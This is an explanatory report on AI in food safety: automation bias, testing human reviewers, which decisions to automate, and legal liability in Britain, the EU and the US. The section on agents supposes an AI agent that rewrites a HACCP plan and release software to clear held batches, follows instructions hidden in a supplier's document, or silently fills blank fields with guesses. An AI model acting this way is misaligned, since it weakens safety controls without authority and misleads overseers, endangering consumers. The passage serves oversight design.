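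If AI did cause part of the drop in Poland, "loss of skill" may be the wrong term for it. The doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. A training course would do little for an expert whose attention has slipped, but someone who never learned the job needs one.

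### How far this carries over to food

The medical results probably apply best to meat inspection, where an inspector looks briefly at the same carcass that a camera system films. A recipe assessor has some advantages over a radiologist. She can repeat a calculation exactly, ring the supplier or send a bottle to a laboratory, and a new product can usually wait a day. But she may see only what the software extracted from a document, while a radiologist sees the whole mammogram.

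Food inspectors also tire when no AI is involved. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel of Harvard, who found that inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. If that decline compounds, they would cite about 12% fewer at the fifth restaurant than at the first. A reviewer working through a long queue of AI recommendations might tire in a similar way, and the easiest option for a tired reviewer is to accept them.

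Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop expected many of the same problems. One said that AI gives people an answer and lulls them into a "false sense of security". Others worried that well-presented certification packs would discourage auditors from challenging them, and that slaughterhouse inspectors would gradually hand over too much responsibility to the AI and lose skills they still needed. Some port officials might avoid using a complex tool if they lacked training or trust in it. These were predictions about hypothetical systems, but the medical experiments make several of them more credible.

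The workshop also raised the possibility, which the hospital studies don't cover, that a badly run food business could use AI to produce plans that look very good but that its staff neither understand nor follow. A HACCP plan for the korma might correctly require a corrective action whenever the kettle fails to hold 70°C for two minutes, while nobody on the night shift knows what that action is. Before such tools existed, a poor plan was often an auditor's first clue that the factory had problems. A well-written plan is now weaker evidence of good management, so the auditor would learn more by asking the kettle operator what happens when a probe fails.

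The FSA Science Council recommended that the Food Standards Agency commission research on how people in the food system work with AI, perhaps through its Advisory Committee for Social Science or with other funders. The research would examine how trust forms, when human oversight weakens and how shortcuts affect people's sense of risk. The Council also warned that essential skills might deteriorate, particularly in small organisations. If a company's only food technologist stopped checking the AI's output, nobody else there would notice.

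### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm. It makes a poor system look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about the system's accuracy by pointing to the reviewer. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility for the system's errors onto the reviewer.

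In the korma factory, for example, a vendor might supply software that recommends when to release a batch. The vendor knows that the software handles failed probes badly, and its contract requires a quality manager to confirm every release. The factory gives her three hundred recommendations a day. When customers fall ill, the log shows that she clicked "confirm", so the investigation starts with her rather than with the vendor or the directors who set her workload.

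An imperfect reviewer can still be better than none. The very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 45.5% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, and a factory that removed such a reviewer without improving the software would let all of the software's errors through. But a reviewer helps only if the factory knows roughly how many errors its reviewers catch and doesn't treat their signatures as proof of safety. The reviewers must also not overturn too many correct outputs, as Boston's inspectors seem to have done.

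Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. Public approval makes less sense for a private factory, but the demand for evidence fits food safety well. Factories already have to validate a cooking step, and a human review that stops unsafe food is also a control. The FSA Science Council's advice that AI should only support decisions needs the same evidence. The Council asks for named, competent people to own each process and for logs that separate the system's output from the human decision. Both are useful, but neither shows how many errors the named person catches.

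### Testing the reviewer

The most direct way for a business to measure whether a reviewer catches the system's mistakes is to have the assessor judge first. She records her own verdict on a recipe, then sees the system's, and can change hers if she gives a reason. The business can later compare her first verdict, the system's verdict and the final decision with the correct answer. If the final decisions are less accurate than the system's verdicts, she is making the results worse by overriding it. If they are less accurate than her first verdicts, seeing the system's verdicts is making her decisions worse. In the Boston study, each inspector ranked restaurants before receiving the list, so the researchers could see what the inspectors would have done without the algorithms.

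Having assessors judge a recipe before they see the system's answer saves no labour, so a company might do this for only a random tenth of its recipes. This would also give assessors regular practice at deciding alone. Workshop participants liked a "two in a box" arrangement, in which an AI system and a human inspector work together. The evidence on automation bias suggests that this would work better if the inspector looked at the carcass before seeing the system's findings.

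To test a reviewer's vigilance, a company has to plant wrong outputs, because planting breaches among the recipes tests only the system. A supervisor takes a recipe with a known breach, shows the assessor a "pass" with a plausible explanation, and records whether she objects. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a blank box stored as zero or a limit taken from the wrong food category, and should appear at different times of day.

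A small number of planted errors can't measure one person's detection rate precisely. If an assessor catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If a team of five catches 60 out of 100, the team's rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show that the review needs changing. Assessors who know about the test may search harder than usual, and planted errors will usually be more frequent than real ones, so the measured rate may be too high. If managers use the results to punish individuals, they will repeat the shift of blame that Green described, and staff will have a strong incentive to learn to spot the planted cases.

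A record of overrides should include the reason for each one and its outcome, as well as the total. GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* proposed "documented exceptions" for data-guided health inspections. In a food company, an assessor who overrules a flag could write "the benzoic acid occurs naturally in cranberries", which a colleague can check, but "looks fine" would not be enough. Suppose she overrules 40 flags in a month and a second assessor, working from the original documents, agrees with 34. The other six could be breaches that she wrongly cleared, so a third person should decide those cases before the products go on sale.

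An override log doesn't include errors that both the system and the reviewer missed. To find these errors, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the passes that the reviewer accepted, without seeing the system's verdict or the reviewer's. One workshop participant wanted people to keep sampling even when a system seems to be working, which is when a busy company is most likely to stop.

Before testing reviewers with planted errors, the company should decide what it will change if they miss too many. It might require them to catch at least 80%. If they caught only 60%, the company could give each reviewer fewer cases or show the supplier's original document next to the system's summary, and then test again. Until the result improved, it would have to assume that reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors.

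## Which decisions can be left to a system, and which become risky?

A factory whose reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors can try to improve the review, or it can ask which decisions need a reviewer at all. The FSA Science Council takes a strict position on the second question. It wrote that "all safety critical decisions should be made by humans", and it does not want AI to replace human judgement in regulatory inspections or at the decision points of a HACCP plan.

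The FSA Science Council's main concern is accountability, since a food business may have to explain a decision that no person made. The Council also noted that most applications had run only in pilots or controlled trials.

In *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems*, Gaddam, who oversees food safety for a company that works with dietary supplements, takes a similar position for manufacturers. She lists final decisions that AI should not make, including hazard analysis, supplier approval, product release and product rejection. One of her reasons is that current AI tools can answer similar requests differently, which fits poorly with a system built on repeatable procedures.

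These are good reasons for caution, but most of them would apply to any machine that acts alone, and food factories have relied on such machines for decades.

### The milk valve and the metal detector

A continuous pasteuriser typically heats milk to 72°C and pumps it through a tube long enough to keep it at that temperature for 15 seconds. A thermometer at the end of the tube controls a valve. Under New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, the valve must send under-heated milk back to the raw side, then release milk forward again once the temperature is legal.

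People can trust the valve partly because its task is narrow and engineers know how fast the milk moves through the tube and how quickly heat kills the bacteria. It also fails safely. Air pressure moves the valve one way, and a spring moves it back when the pressure is lost, as Rodem's *762 Flo Diversion Valve Manual* (2021) describes. In a diversion valve, the spring moves the valve to the position that returns the milk, so a burst air line stops production and no raw milk gets through.

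The last reason is that dairies and regulators expect the equipment to go wrong. *Requirements Batch Vat Pasteurization*, from Florida's agriculture department (FDACS), describes recording thermometers as "not entirely reliable", so it requires a second, simpler thermometer to check them. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Dairy processing* lists what the pasteuriser's chart should record, including when the valve was in the forward position and the operator's explanation of anything unusual. Inspectors also seal some of the controls. If someone has to break a seal for a test, the Alabama Administrative Code allows only the health officer, or a qualified person the officer accepts, to replace it.

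Metal detectors meet these conditions less well. According to Thermo Fisher's *Advanced product inspection techniques*, a detector that finds metal triggers a device that removes the pack or stops the line. It also passes every other pack without anyone checking it. Companies may rely on a detector in a customer's factory. According to FDA's *Metal Inclusion*, a business that sells frozen fish blocks need not treat metal as a significant hazard if its customers have assured it that the fish sticks made from them will go through a detector.

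The physics of metal detection is well understood, but automatic detection and rejection can still fail. A needle or piece of wire can produce a signal ten to a hundred times stronger in one orientation than in another. Most test pieces are balls, which give the same signal in every orientation, so a detector that finds every ball may still miss a wire. The air jet that blows a bad pack off the belt can also fail if the pressure drops.

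Factories manage the risk of a faulty metal detector by testing it frequently. Engineering Update's *Food Metal Detector Automatic Testing Explainer* gives the usual times as the start and end of every shift and regular intervals in between, often hourly. If the detector passes at nine o'clock and fails at ten, the factory has to hold and rescreen that hour's packs, which it can do only if they are still in the building.

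Like a metal detector, an AI x-ray system can reject packs and be tested every hour. But because it has learned from images, nobody can fully predict which bones or bits of plastic it will miss, and an update may change what it misses. One participant in a workshop run by the FSA Science Council imagined telling officials after a recall that the factory used "an AI trained x-ray system", and expected the agency to ask how it had been trained. The system needs a wider range of test objects than a metal detector does, and a fresh validation after each update. Requiring a person to approve every rejected pack would add very little.

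The Council's text lets businesses assign tasks to algorithms under human supervision, provided that they validate the process and routinely verify that the tools still work. A dairy already validates and checks its valve in this way. The Council's position is therefore easier to defend if it means that people must set the limits, check the machine and answer for the result. Requiring a person to decide every case would hold AI to a stricter standard than any other equipment, whatever the risk.

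### What makes a decision risky to delegate

The risk depends heavily on whether the system can only stop food or can also release it. If software wrongly holds the korma, the factory loses time and perhaps 1,800 trays, but if it wrongly releases it, people eat undercooked chicken. Stopping food can also cause harm, because chilled food loses shelf life while it waits, and staff who see ten false stops a week will look for a way around the system. Needlessly stopping a specialised infant formula with no close substitute could endanger children.

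Some decisions also leave time to correct a mistake. A label draft is easy to change until the factory prints it. A batch can stay in the cold store until a laboratory result arrives, but once it ships, customers may eat the food before anyone discovers the error.

A third difference is between applying a fixed rule and making a judgement. Applying "at least 70°C for two minutes" takes no discretion when the record is complete. If one probe has failed, it takes judgement to decide whether readings from two working probes are enough to assess the chicken next to the failed one. Even a perfect rule covers only the hazards its writers knew about, so food with a new hazard will usually pass.

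The table applies these distinctions to nine decisions. It assumes that the business or authority has tested the system for the task in question.

| Decision | What a system could do alone | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Return an incomplete form to the supplier | Which of two conflicting documents to believe |
| Label draft | Write it, and block one with a mandatory item missing | Whether to print it |
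| Allergen statement | Block the label if a specification is blank or has changed | Whether to remove an allergen or add a "may contain" warning |
| Batch release | Hold any batch, and release one with complete records well inside every limit | Whether to release a batch with a gap in its record |
| Process deviation | Divert or quarantine the food | Whether the food is safe, and what caused the fault |
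| Change to a critical limit | Collect evidence for a proposal | Whether to change it, after a new validation |
| Border clearance | Clear low-risk goods under current, tested rules | Which goods count as low-risk, especially after an outbreak |
| Product recall | Block unsold stock and trace the rest | Whether to recall, and what to tell the public |
| New ingredient | Find and sort the studies | Whether the ingredient is safe enough to authorise |

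Allergen statements for declared ingredients are mostly simple list-matching. The risk lies in removing an allergen. If the software wrongly deletes "mustard" from the korma label, someone may have a severe reaction, whereas wrongly keeping it means some customers avoid a curry they could have eaten. A "may contain" warning needs a person because no specification shows how well the factory cleans its line.

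Changing a critical limit is more dangerous than releasing a batch, because a wrong release affects only that batch. Entering a limit of 67°C instead of 70°C affects every later batch, and the monitoring system will report that all of them comply. New ingredients raise the same problem on a larger scale and may carry a hazard that nobody has studied.

In a recall, waiting is dangerous because the food is already on sale. A system that puts the remaining stock on hold within seconds could prevent illness, and the factory can release the stock if the alarm proves false. A public warning is harder to take back, and repeated false warnings might teach shoppers to ignore later ones, so a person should quickly decide whether to issue one.

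### Passes that nobody reviews

If people review only the cases that the software flags, every pass is an autonomous decision, even if the compliance team describes the software as decision support. In the earlier example of 10,000 recipes, assessors would decide the 1,170 flagged cases. The software alone would decide the other 8,830, including all ten of the breaches it missed.

The US FDA screens import shipments with PREDICT, a rule-based system that scores each product line in an import entry. The US health department's privacy assessment, *Predictive Risk-Based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking*, states that PREDICT provides "risk-based recommendations" to reviewers, but that lines with a relatively low risk score go through without further review and reviewers receive only the rest. An FDA document describes an officer who considers the tool's recommendation and then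 makes the final one, but this can apply only to the lines an officer sees.

The arrangement may still be sensible. The FDA wanted more automated "May Proceed" decisions so that reviewers would have time for riskier goods. FDA's *Entry Review* lists missing information among the reasons for sending an entry to a person, which is a safe default. But the agency also listed the lack of assessment of PREDICT's rules as a weakness. Only checking a random sample of the released lines would show how many bad shipments get through.

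When an inspection post has reached its capacity, the timed-out decision contingency feature in Britain's border system can clear low- and medium-risk animal products from the EU without anyone having checked the documents or the food. This is a much worse reason to release a shipment than a low PREDICT score, which is at least based on information about the shipment.

In January 2025, Germany reported foot-and-mouth disease, which threatens livestock, and Britain banned the affected products. *UK-EU trade* (2025), a report by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, found that the border system kept clearing banned goods automatically for six days. Officials at the environment department, Defra, needed that long to identify more than 1,100 affected product codes. Updating the software then took less than six hours. Defra had earlier told The Grocer that it updated the system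 on 15 January, after four days. Defra could not give the MPs a reliable count of the consignments that got through.

The software contained no AI and probably worked as designed, but its list of hazards was out of date. Defra might have done better to stop all German meat and dairy at once, which would not have required the full list, and then release unaffected products as officials identified them. When outbreaks later occurred in Slovakia and Hungary, Defra updated the system immediately.

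Dishonest importers can also exploit automatic clearance. The Committee heard that some declared goods as low-risk shortly before or after arrival so that the system would clear them. In *Food*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Eagle (2025) maintained that automatic clearance covers lower-risk categories and has minimal impact on biosecurity controls. But when an MP asked how often the time-out had cleared medium-risk animal products, Zeichner (2025), in *Animal Products*, gave no figure and said that local authorities would hold the data. Without counting the automatic clearances and inspecting some of the goods, it's hard to see how anyone could know that the impact is minimal. Defra has since accepted many of the Committee's recommendations, according to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *DEFRA learns lessons from Committee* (2025).

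### A rule for releasing a batch

A factory can put rough numbers on the choice between releasing and holding a batch that its software has passed. Let *p* be the chance that the batch is nevertheless in breach, *L* the loss from releasing a bad batch, and *H* the cost of holding a good one. The expected loss from release is *p* × *L*. The expected cost of holding is (1 − *p*) × *H*, if the factory would have had to destroy a bad batch anyway. It should then release the batch if

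$$p \times L < (1-p) \times H$$

If *p* is 0.11%, the share of passed recipes that were in breach in the earlier example, and *H* is £2,000, the expected cost of holding a batch is about £1,998. The expected loss from releasing it is £550 if a bad batch would cost £500,000, so the factory can release it. At £5 million, the expected loss rises to £5,500 and the factory should hold it. The two options break even when a bad batch would cost about £1.8 million. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a single accuracy threshold for autonomous release makes little sense.

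Rearranging the rule shows how low *p* has to be:

$$p < \frac{H}{L+H}$$

That is about 0.4% for the £500,000 loss and 0.04% for the £5 million loss. By the rule of three, the factory would need about 750 passed batches without a breach to support the first figure and about 7,500 to support the second, and experts would have to examine each one thoroughly. At 2,000 batches a year, the first test would take four and a half months and the second almost four years, by which time the supplier will surely have changed the software.

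Before such a test is finished, nobody knows *p*, and using its most likely value can lead to the wrong decision. For example, there might be a 90% chance that *p* is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it is 5% because the software misreads a supplier's new form. The average is 0.545%. At a loss of £500,000, releasing the batch costs an expected £2,725 and holding it costs £1,989, so the factory should hold it. Using only the likelier value of 0.05% would have favoured release.

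The rule also treats each batch separately. In 1,000 batches, a *p* of 0.11% means about one bad batch on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. But if they all come from one misread clause, there might be a 0.11% chance that all 1,000 batches are bad and a 99.89% chance that none are. The average is the same, but a company that could survive one recall might not survive 1,000 bad batches. A single software update can introduce the same new mistake at every site at once, which is unlikely to happen when each factory relies on its own quality manager.

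Linked failures of this kind already happen in the food supply. *Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026) describes the contamination of infant formula with cereulide, a bacterial toxin. Investigators initially traced it to one ingredient that more than one manufacturer used, an oil rich in a fatty acid found in breast milk. If those manufacturers had also used the same software to approve the oil's paperwork, a second company's approval would have given them no new evidence about the oil.

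A more basic problem is deciding whose losses *L* should include. A company might count £500,000 for destroyed stock, refunds and lost orders. If illness among its customers adds another £4.5 million of harm that the company doesn't pay for, it would choose release based on its own losses but holding based on the full £5 million. Fines and compensation narrow the gap, but a manufacturer shouldn't choose *L* from its accounts alone. For a severe allergen, many people would refuse to weigh a death against the cost of a delayed lorry, however high that cost.

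Finally, the factory has a third option, which is to have someone check the batch. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong passes and wrongly holds a share *w* of the good batches, the review is worth, before her wages,

$$p\,c\,L - w(1-p)H$$

If *L* is £500,000, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong passes and wrongly holds 1% of the good batches is worth about £255 per batch. Ten minutes spent looking at a temperature curve costs far less, so a person should check the batch even though, under the first rule, release was better than a full hold. For a trivial labelling error with a loss of £5,000, the same reviewer prevents £2.75 of expected loss but causes £20 of needless delay, so it is better to let the system decide without a reviewer.

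### The case for more autonomy, in stages

Without an automatic decision, there is often no decision or a hurried one. The MPs' report includes evidence that the port of Felixstowe had seven official veterinarians in post and nine vacancies. With so many posts unfilled, the port can't follow a rule that a vet must examine every consignment, and a long queue creates pressure to let the time-out clear goods unseen. A tested system that cleared the safest consignments could give the seven vets more time for the others.

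Machines are also much faster and more consistent than people at some tasks. An automatic control operates a milk valve more reliably than a person could by watching a thermometer and turning the valve by hand. Software can read all of a factory's records every day, while auditors see a selection occasionally, and it applies a written limit the same way on day and night shifts. Processing Magazine's *Strengthening food safety management with automatic testing* describes a grain mill where staff dropped metal test balls through a detector every hour, with inconsistent results, until the mill installed automatic tests. The article promotes that product, but the problem it describes is believable.

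Some workshop participants saw automating routine checks as a major opportunity because it would free people to investigate defects and find the causes of failures. One suggestion was that restricting AI to existing tasks would be a missed opportunity. Participants also proposed "assurance blueprints" that would list the decisions reserved for people, and suggested that a regulator might oversee each stage of the slaughterhouse trial.

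The korma factory could also proceed in stages, starting with a hidden trial like the one described for recipes. It could then let the software hold batches but not release them. This is a fairly low-risk way to gain experience, because a manager will see any batch held by mistake, and a batch the software fails to hold will still go through the usual checks. Managers must keep checking the batches it passes as carefully as before, or the software will in practice be releasing them.

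Next, the factory could let the system release only batches of an established recipe with three working probes and a total heat treatment well above the minimum. A person would decide on the rest. The 750 clean batches would have to come from this group, since a clean record with other, easier products is weak evidence about korma. One bad batch among the 750 would raise the plausible breach rate to about 0.6%, above the 0.4% that the release rule allows at a loss of £500,000. The factory would then have to fix the cause and extend the trial.

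Autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. If the factory installs a new model or changes a kettle, or if the software misses a test case, the factory should return the software to an earlier stage until it has been validated again. People need enough practice to take over when this happens. Some decisions may never reach the last stage. A manufacturer that changes a critical limit twice a year can't collect hundreds of comparable cases, and it would save almost no labour by automating the decision.

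### Agents that can change things

In the examples so far, the software gives a decision on a single case. An AI agent can also act on other systems, for example by emailing a supplier, editing a specification, revising the HACCP plan or adjusting a kettle. The FSA Science Council specifically advised against delegating safety-critical decisions to AI agents.

An agent's actions can each seem low-risk but be risky in combination. For example, a manager might ask an agent to reduce the number of held batches. The agent finds that failed probes cause most of the holds, rewrites the plan to require only two probes, updates the release software to match and clears the backlog. Each step looks like routine administration, but together they weaken a safety control and release food under the weakened control. An auditor may not notice the change if the records match the new plan.

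CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance on AI in plant control systems from nine cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and other countries. The significant risks it lists include process models that drift over time and ways to bypass safety processes. The guidance was written for critical infrastructure, but a kettle controller has the same weakness if the program that schedules production can also change the minimum temperature.

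A factory can restrict an AI agent in the way that seals on a pasteuriser restrict its operator, who can run the machine every day but can't alter the sealed settings. The factory can let the agent read the temperature records and draft a change to the plan, but withhold the password that puts the change into effect. The cut-off that stops undercooked food should run on separate equipment that the agent can't reach. Written instructions to the agent are a weaker safeguard, because a language model may misread them or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in a supplier's document.

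Agents that handle only documents need limits too. An agent that tidies supplier files might fill in a blank preservative field with "none" because most similar products contain none. Staff would then not see the blank that should have prompted them to call the supplier. The agent should leave the original form unchanged and add its guess as a separate entry, marked as a guess.

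## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong decision?

If software at the korma factory releases an undercooked batch, the factory is legally responsible, just as it would be if the quality manager had released it. Nobody can sue or prosecute the software, because only people and organisations can be defendants. It is less clear whether the factory would have a defence, which tasks still need a person, and what the company that sold the software owes anyone.

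### The operator's duty

Article 14 of the EU's general food law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, bans unsafe food from the market. Article 17 requires food business operators to ensure and verify that their food complies with the law. Article 19 requires them to withdraw or recall food that turns out to be unsafe. Great Britain kept all three duties after Brexit. Paul Armstrong, a commercial lawyer interviewed by New Food, said that a business whose AI system gets one of these duties wrong "can’t point to that system provider".

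Article 5 of Regulation (EC) No 852/2004 requires operators, except primary producers such as farmers, to run permanent procedures based on the HACCP principles and show the authority evidence that they do so. They must also review the procedures whenever they modify the product, the process or any step. Replacing a manager's check with software probably counts as such a modification. The people who develop and maintain the procedures need adequate training in HACCP.

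Neither regulation requires a person to decide each case at a critical control point, so a dairy can lawfully let the milk valve work automatically. The FSA Science Council goes further than the law in saying that humans should make all safety-critical decisions. Ignoring this advice would not be an offence, but it might make it harder for a factory to defend itself after something went wrong.

### Could an AI tool support a due diligence defence?

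Under section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990, a business that has broken food law in Great Britain can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid the offence. Roughly, the precautions are the controls a business sets up, and diligence means making sure they work in practice. The hygiene regulations contain a similar defence. In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties, so the defences differ from country to country.

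The law was harsher before the 1990 Act. In *Smedleys v Breed* (1974), the House of Lords upheld a cannery's conviction over a single caterpillar in a tin of peas. The factory had produced about 3.5 million tins that season and received four complaints about foreign matter. Machines and people had inspected the peas, but the caterpillar was about the same size, weight and colour as a pea. The earlier Act excused foreign matter only if it was an unavoidable consequence of the process, and an inspector could have spotted this caterpillar. Under the 1990 Act, the cannery could have argued that its inspection was as careful as anyone could reasonably expect. A business whose AI system misses an occasional breach can make the same argument.

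How far a business may rely on somebody else's check depends on the circumstances. In *Carrick District Council v Taunton Vale Meat Traders* (1994), the High Court accepted that a meat company could rely on an official meat inspector who had passed the meat as fit. But in *Garrett v Boots* (1980), a case about lead in pencils under a different Act, the court held that it was not enough for Boots to tell its suppliers to comply with the legal limit without testing random samples. The court also recognised that a village shop might not have to do as much as a large retailer.

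An AI vendor's assurance seems closer to the pencil supplier's promise than to the inspector's verdict, because the vendor is selling something and has no official duty to examine the food. Suppose the soft drink company is prosecuted for excess benzoic acid that its software missed because it read a blank box as zero. The company's defence would be fairly strong if it had tested the software on incomplete forms, had people re-examine a sample of passes, and acted on the errors they found. The defence would be weak if the company had relied only on a brochure's claim of "higher accuracy". A manager's signature on the pass would add little if she had ninety seconds to review it and never saw the supplier's form.

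The FSA Science Council warns that the due diligence defences on which food law depends could be undermined if businesses can't explain, audit and challenge what their AI tools produce. A company that can't show why its software passed the drink will struggle to prove that it took care.

If the company wants to blame the vendor, it must normally name the vendor to the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. Section 20 of the Act also lets the authorities prosecute another person whose "act or default" caused the offence, whether or not they prosecute the food business. That person could be a vendor that knew its software mishandled blank boxes and said nothing, or the quality manager who clicked "confirm", so there is some legal basis for Green's worry about reviewers taking the blame. Directors can also be guilty under section 36 if the company's offence results from their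 neglect.

Shops can defend themselves more easily. A corner shop that sells the korma in its sealed tray, under the maker's name, can rely on the manufacturer if it had no reason to suspect a problem. A supermarket that sells the korma under its own brand must also show that it made reasonable checks or that it was reasonable to rely on the supplier's checks. The company that cooked the korma can't defend itself in either of these ways.

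### Tasks that US rules reserve for people

American rules are more specific about who must do what. The main one for packaged food is 21 CFR Part 117, which *Welcome to the Machine* (Minsk, Dona and colleagues, 2025) summarises for food companies. A factory needs a written food safety plan with a hazard analysis, preventive controls such as cooking or allergen separation, and procedures for monitoring and correcting them. When the paper was written in June 2025, the FDA had no food safety regulations specific to AI.

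Section 117.180 lists the tasks that a "preventive controls qualified individual", someone with suitable training or job experience, must do or oversee. These include preparing the food safety plan, validating the controls, reviewing the records and reanalysing the plan. The individual need not be an employee. A language model can draft a plan under this rule, but a qualified individual has to oversee the work.

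The words "or oversee" plainly allow a less qualified colleague to review temperature records under supervision, and the regulation does not explicitly require that reviewer to be human. A factory could therefore argue that software may review the records if the qualified individual checks how well it does so. The argument is weaker if that person only receives a weekly summary.

The timing of the review also matters, and it depends on the food.

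| Food | US regulation | Who reviews the production records | Before the food ships? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most packaged food | 21 CFR 117.165 | A qualified individual, or someone that person oversees | Not necessarily: normally within seven working days |
| Meat and poultry products | 9 CFR 417.5 | The plant; where practicable, someone who did not make the record signs | Yes |
| Low-acid canned food | 21 CFR 113.100 | A trained or experienced representative of plant management | Yes, and within one working day |

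A chilled vegetable curry could reach a customer's kitchen before a qualified person reviews its cooking record. A chicken korma generally comes under the Department of Agriculture instead of the FDA, so the plant would have to review the record before shipping the product.

The strictest rule applies when canned food has been heated too little, because spores of the bacterium that causes botulism can survive and produce toxin in a sealed can. Suppose a canner of chickpea curry finds that its pressure cooker ran two degrees below the set temperature. Under 21 CFR 113.89, it must fully reprocess the cans or set them aside for evaluation by a "competent processing authority", usually a specialist in heat processing at a laboratory, university or large company. Unless the evaluation shows that the heat was enough to eliminate any dangerous microbes, the canner must reprocess or destroy the cans.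 Software could find the affected cans, block them and calculate how much heat they received, but it can't release them on its own, however accurate its calculation is.

US law lets a company use a food ingredient without FDA approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for that use, and the company can decide that this test is met without notifying the agency. According to a CNN report cited by Minsk and colleagues, nearly 99% of new chemicals in food and food packaging since 2000 came to market by this route. The health secretary announced in March 2025 that he intended to end it. An AI system could collect the safety studies, but its opinion would not count, because the law relies on the judgement of qualified experts.

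A manufacturer's care matters less in an American food injury claim than in a British prosecution. Bill Marler, a lawyer for people injured by food, explains in IFT's *Accountability Doesn't Change* that manufacturers are strictly liable. He has to prove that the food was defective and caused the harm, and it makes no difference whether the company used AI well, badly or not at all. A shop that only resells a sealed can is liable if it breached a duty of care. Marler expects AI to become part of the standard of care that courts apply to such businesses, so a retailer might one day be at fault for not using it.

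Executives can also be criminally responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined only $250. He had left sanitation to subordinates he considered dependable, but he had the authority to prevent the problem. Delegating the job to software probably wouldn't protect an executive any better.

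### When is a food tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most software that checks recipes, labels or batch records falls outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. High-risk systems need risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale.

The first way a system can count as high-risk is as a safety component of a regulated product. The Act lists product laws, such as those on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, and the system counts as high-risk only if the relevant law also requires an independent body to assess the product. A robot that uses machine learning to stop its blade when a worker's hand comes near could plausibly qualify. Food law isn't on the list, so a program that checks benzoic acid in a drink doesn't qualify this way, even though a mistake could affect far more people than a fault in the robot.

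Some equipment is harder to classify. A canner's pressure cooker is regulated pressure equipment because it could burst and hurt people nearby. AI that prevents a burst serves the purpose of that law, but AI that judges whether the chickpeas got hot enough protects the people who eat them instead. Machinery law, however, requires food machines to be built so that they don't cause infection or sickness, so a vendor whose AI controls a slicer's automatic cleaning should get legal advice before assuming that the Act doesn't apply.

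The second way is through Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, credit, policing and migration. Checking food isn't on the list. The entry on borders concerns people, so software that reads a shipment's health certificate isn't covered. But a food company's AI system may be covered if it evaluates staff. Minsk and colleagues mention that the American meat company Tyson Foods has explored cameras that monitor hygiene compliance. In an EU factory, a system that scored individual workers on how they washed their hands would probably be a high-risk employment use. The same could apply to an AI system that ranked quality managers by how many planted errors they caught.

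An amending law, known as the Omnibus, also delayed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The negotiations also dealt with the overlap between the Act and machinery law, so a machine builder needs the amended text. In July, the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft, open for consultation until the 23rd, as New Food reported. A company that classified its system using the draft should check the result against the final version once it is available.

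Britain has no equivalent Act. Food, consumer, data protection and product liability law apply to AI depending on how a business uses it. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has told businesses that they remain responsible when an AI agent acts illegally, even if another company supplied the agent. A supermarket would therefore be responsible if its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a korma was free from nuts.

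### Why a sole trader has rights that a company lacks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A sole trader's hygiene record is personal data because it is also information about the owner, but a limited company's generally isn't, because the GDPR does not cover companies as such. A one-person company named after its owner is a borderline case.

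Suppose a council used software to set and publish hygiene ratings without involving an inspector. A rating of 1 could ruin the woman's business, so it would probably be significant enough for the rules to apply, while moving her next inspection forward by a month probably would not. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but set tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The woman would still be entitled to receive information about the decision, respond to it, have a person intervene and contest the result.

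A decision can fall under these rules even when a person is involved. The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if an officer approved every predicted rating without looking at the kitchen, the ratings might count as solely automated decisions.

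### Can an official leave a decision to software?

Public law limits who may use an official power. Under section 10 of the Food Safety Act, an officer authorised in writing by the authority may serve an improvement notice if the officer has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a business is breaking certain regulations. Software can supply the grounds, for example by finding a month of cold-store readings at 11°C, but the officer has to hold the belief. A business could challenge a notice that the officer signed without considering the evidence.

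Public bodies can delegate many powers, but usually to other people. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through its committees and officers. The retained EU regulation on official controls, 2017/625, allows authorities to delegate certain control tasks to outside bodies or individuals. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows computers to decide benefit claims, and makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation. The Food Safety Act has no such provision, so an authority that wanted software to serve notices by itself would be safer asking Parliament for one.

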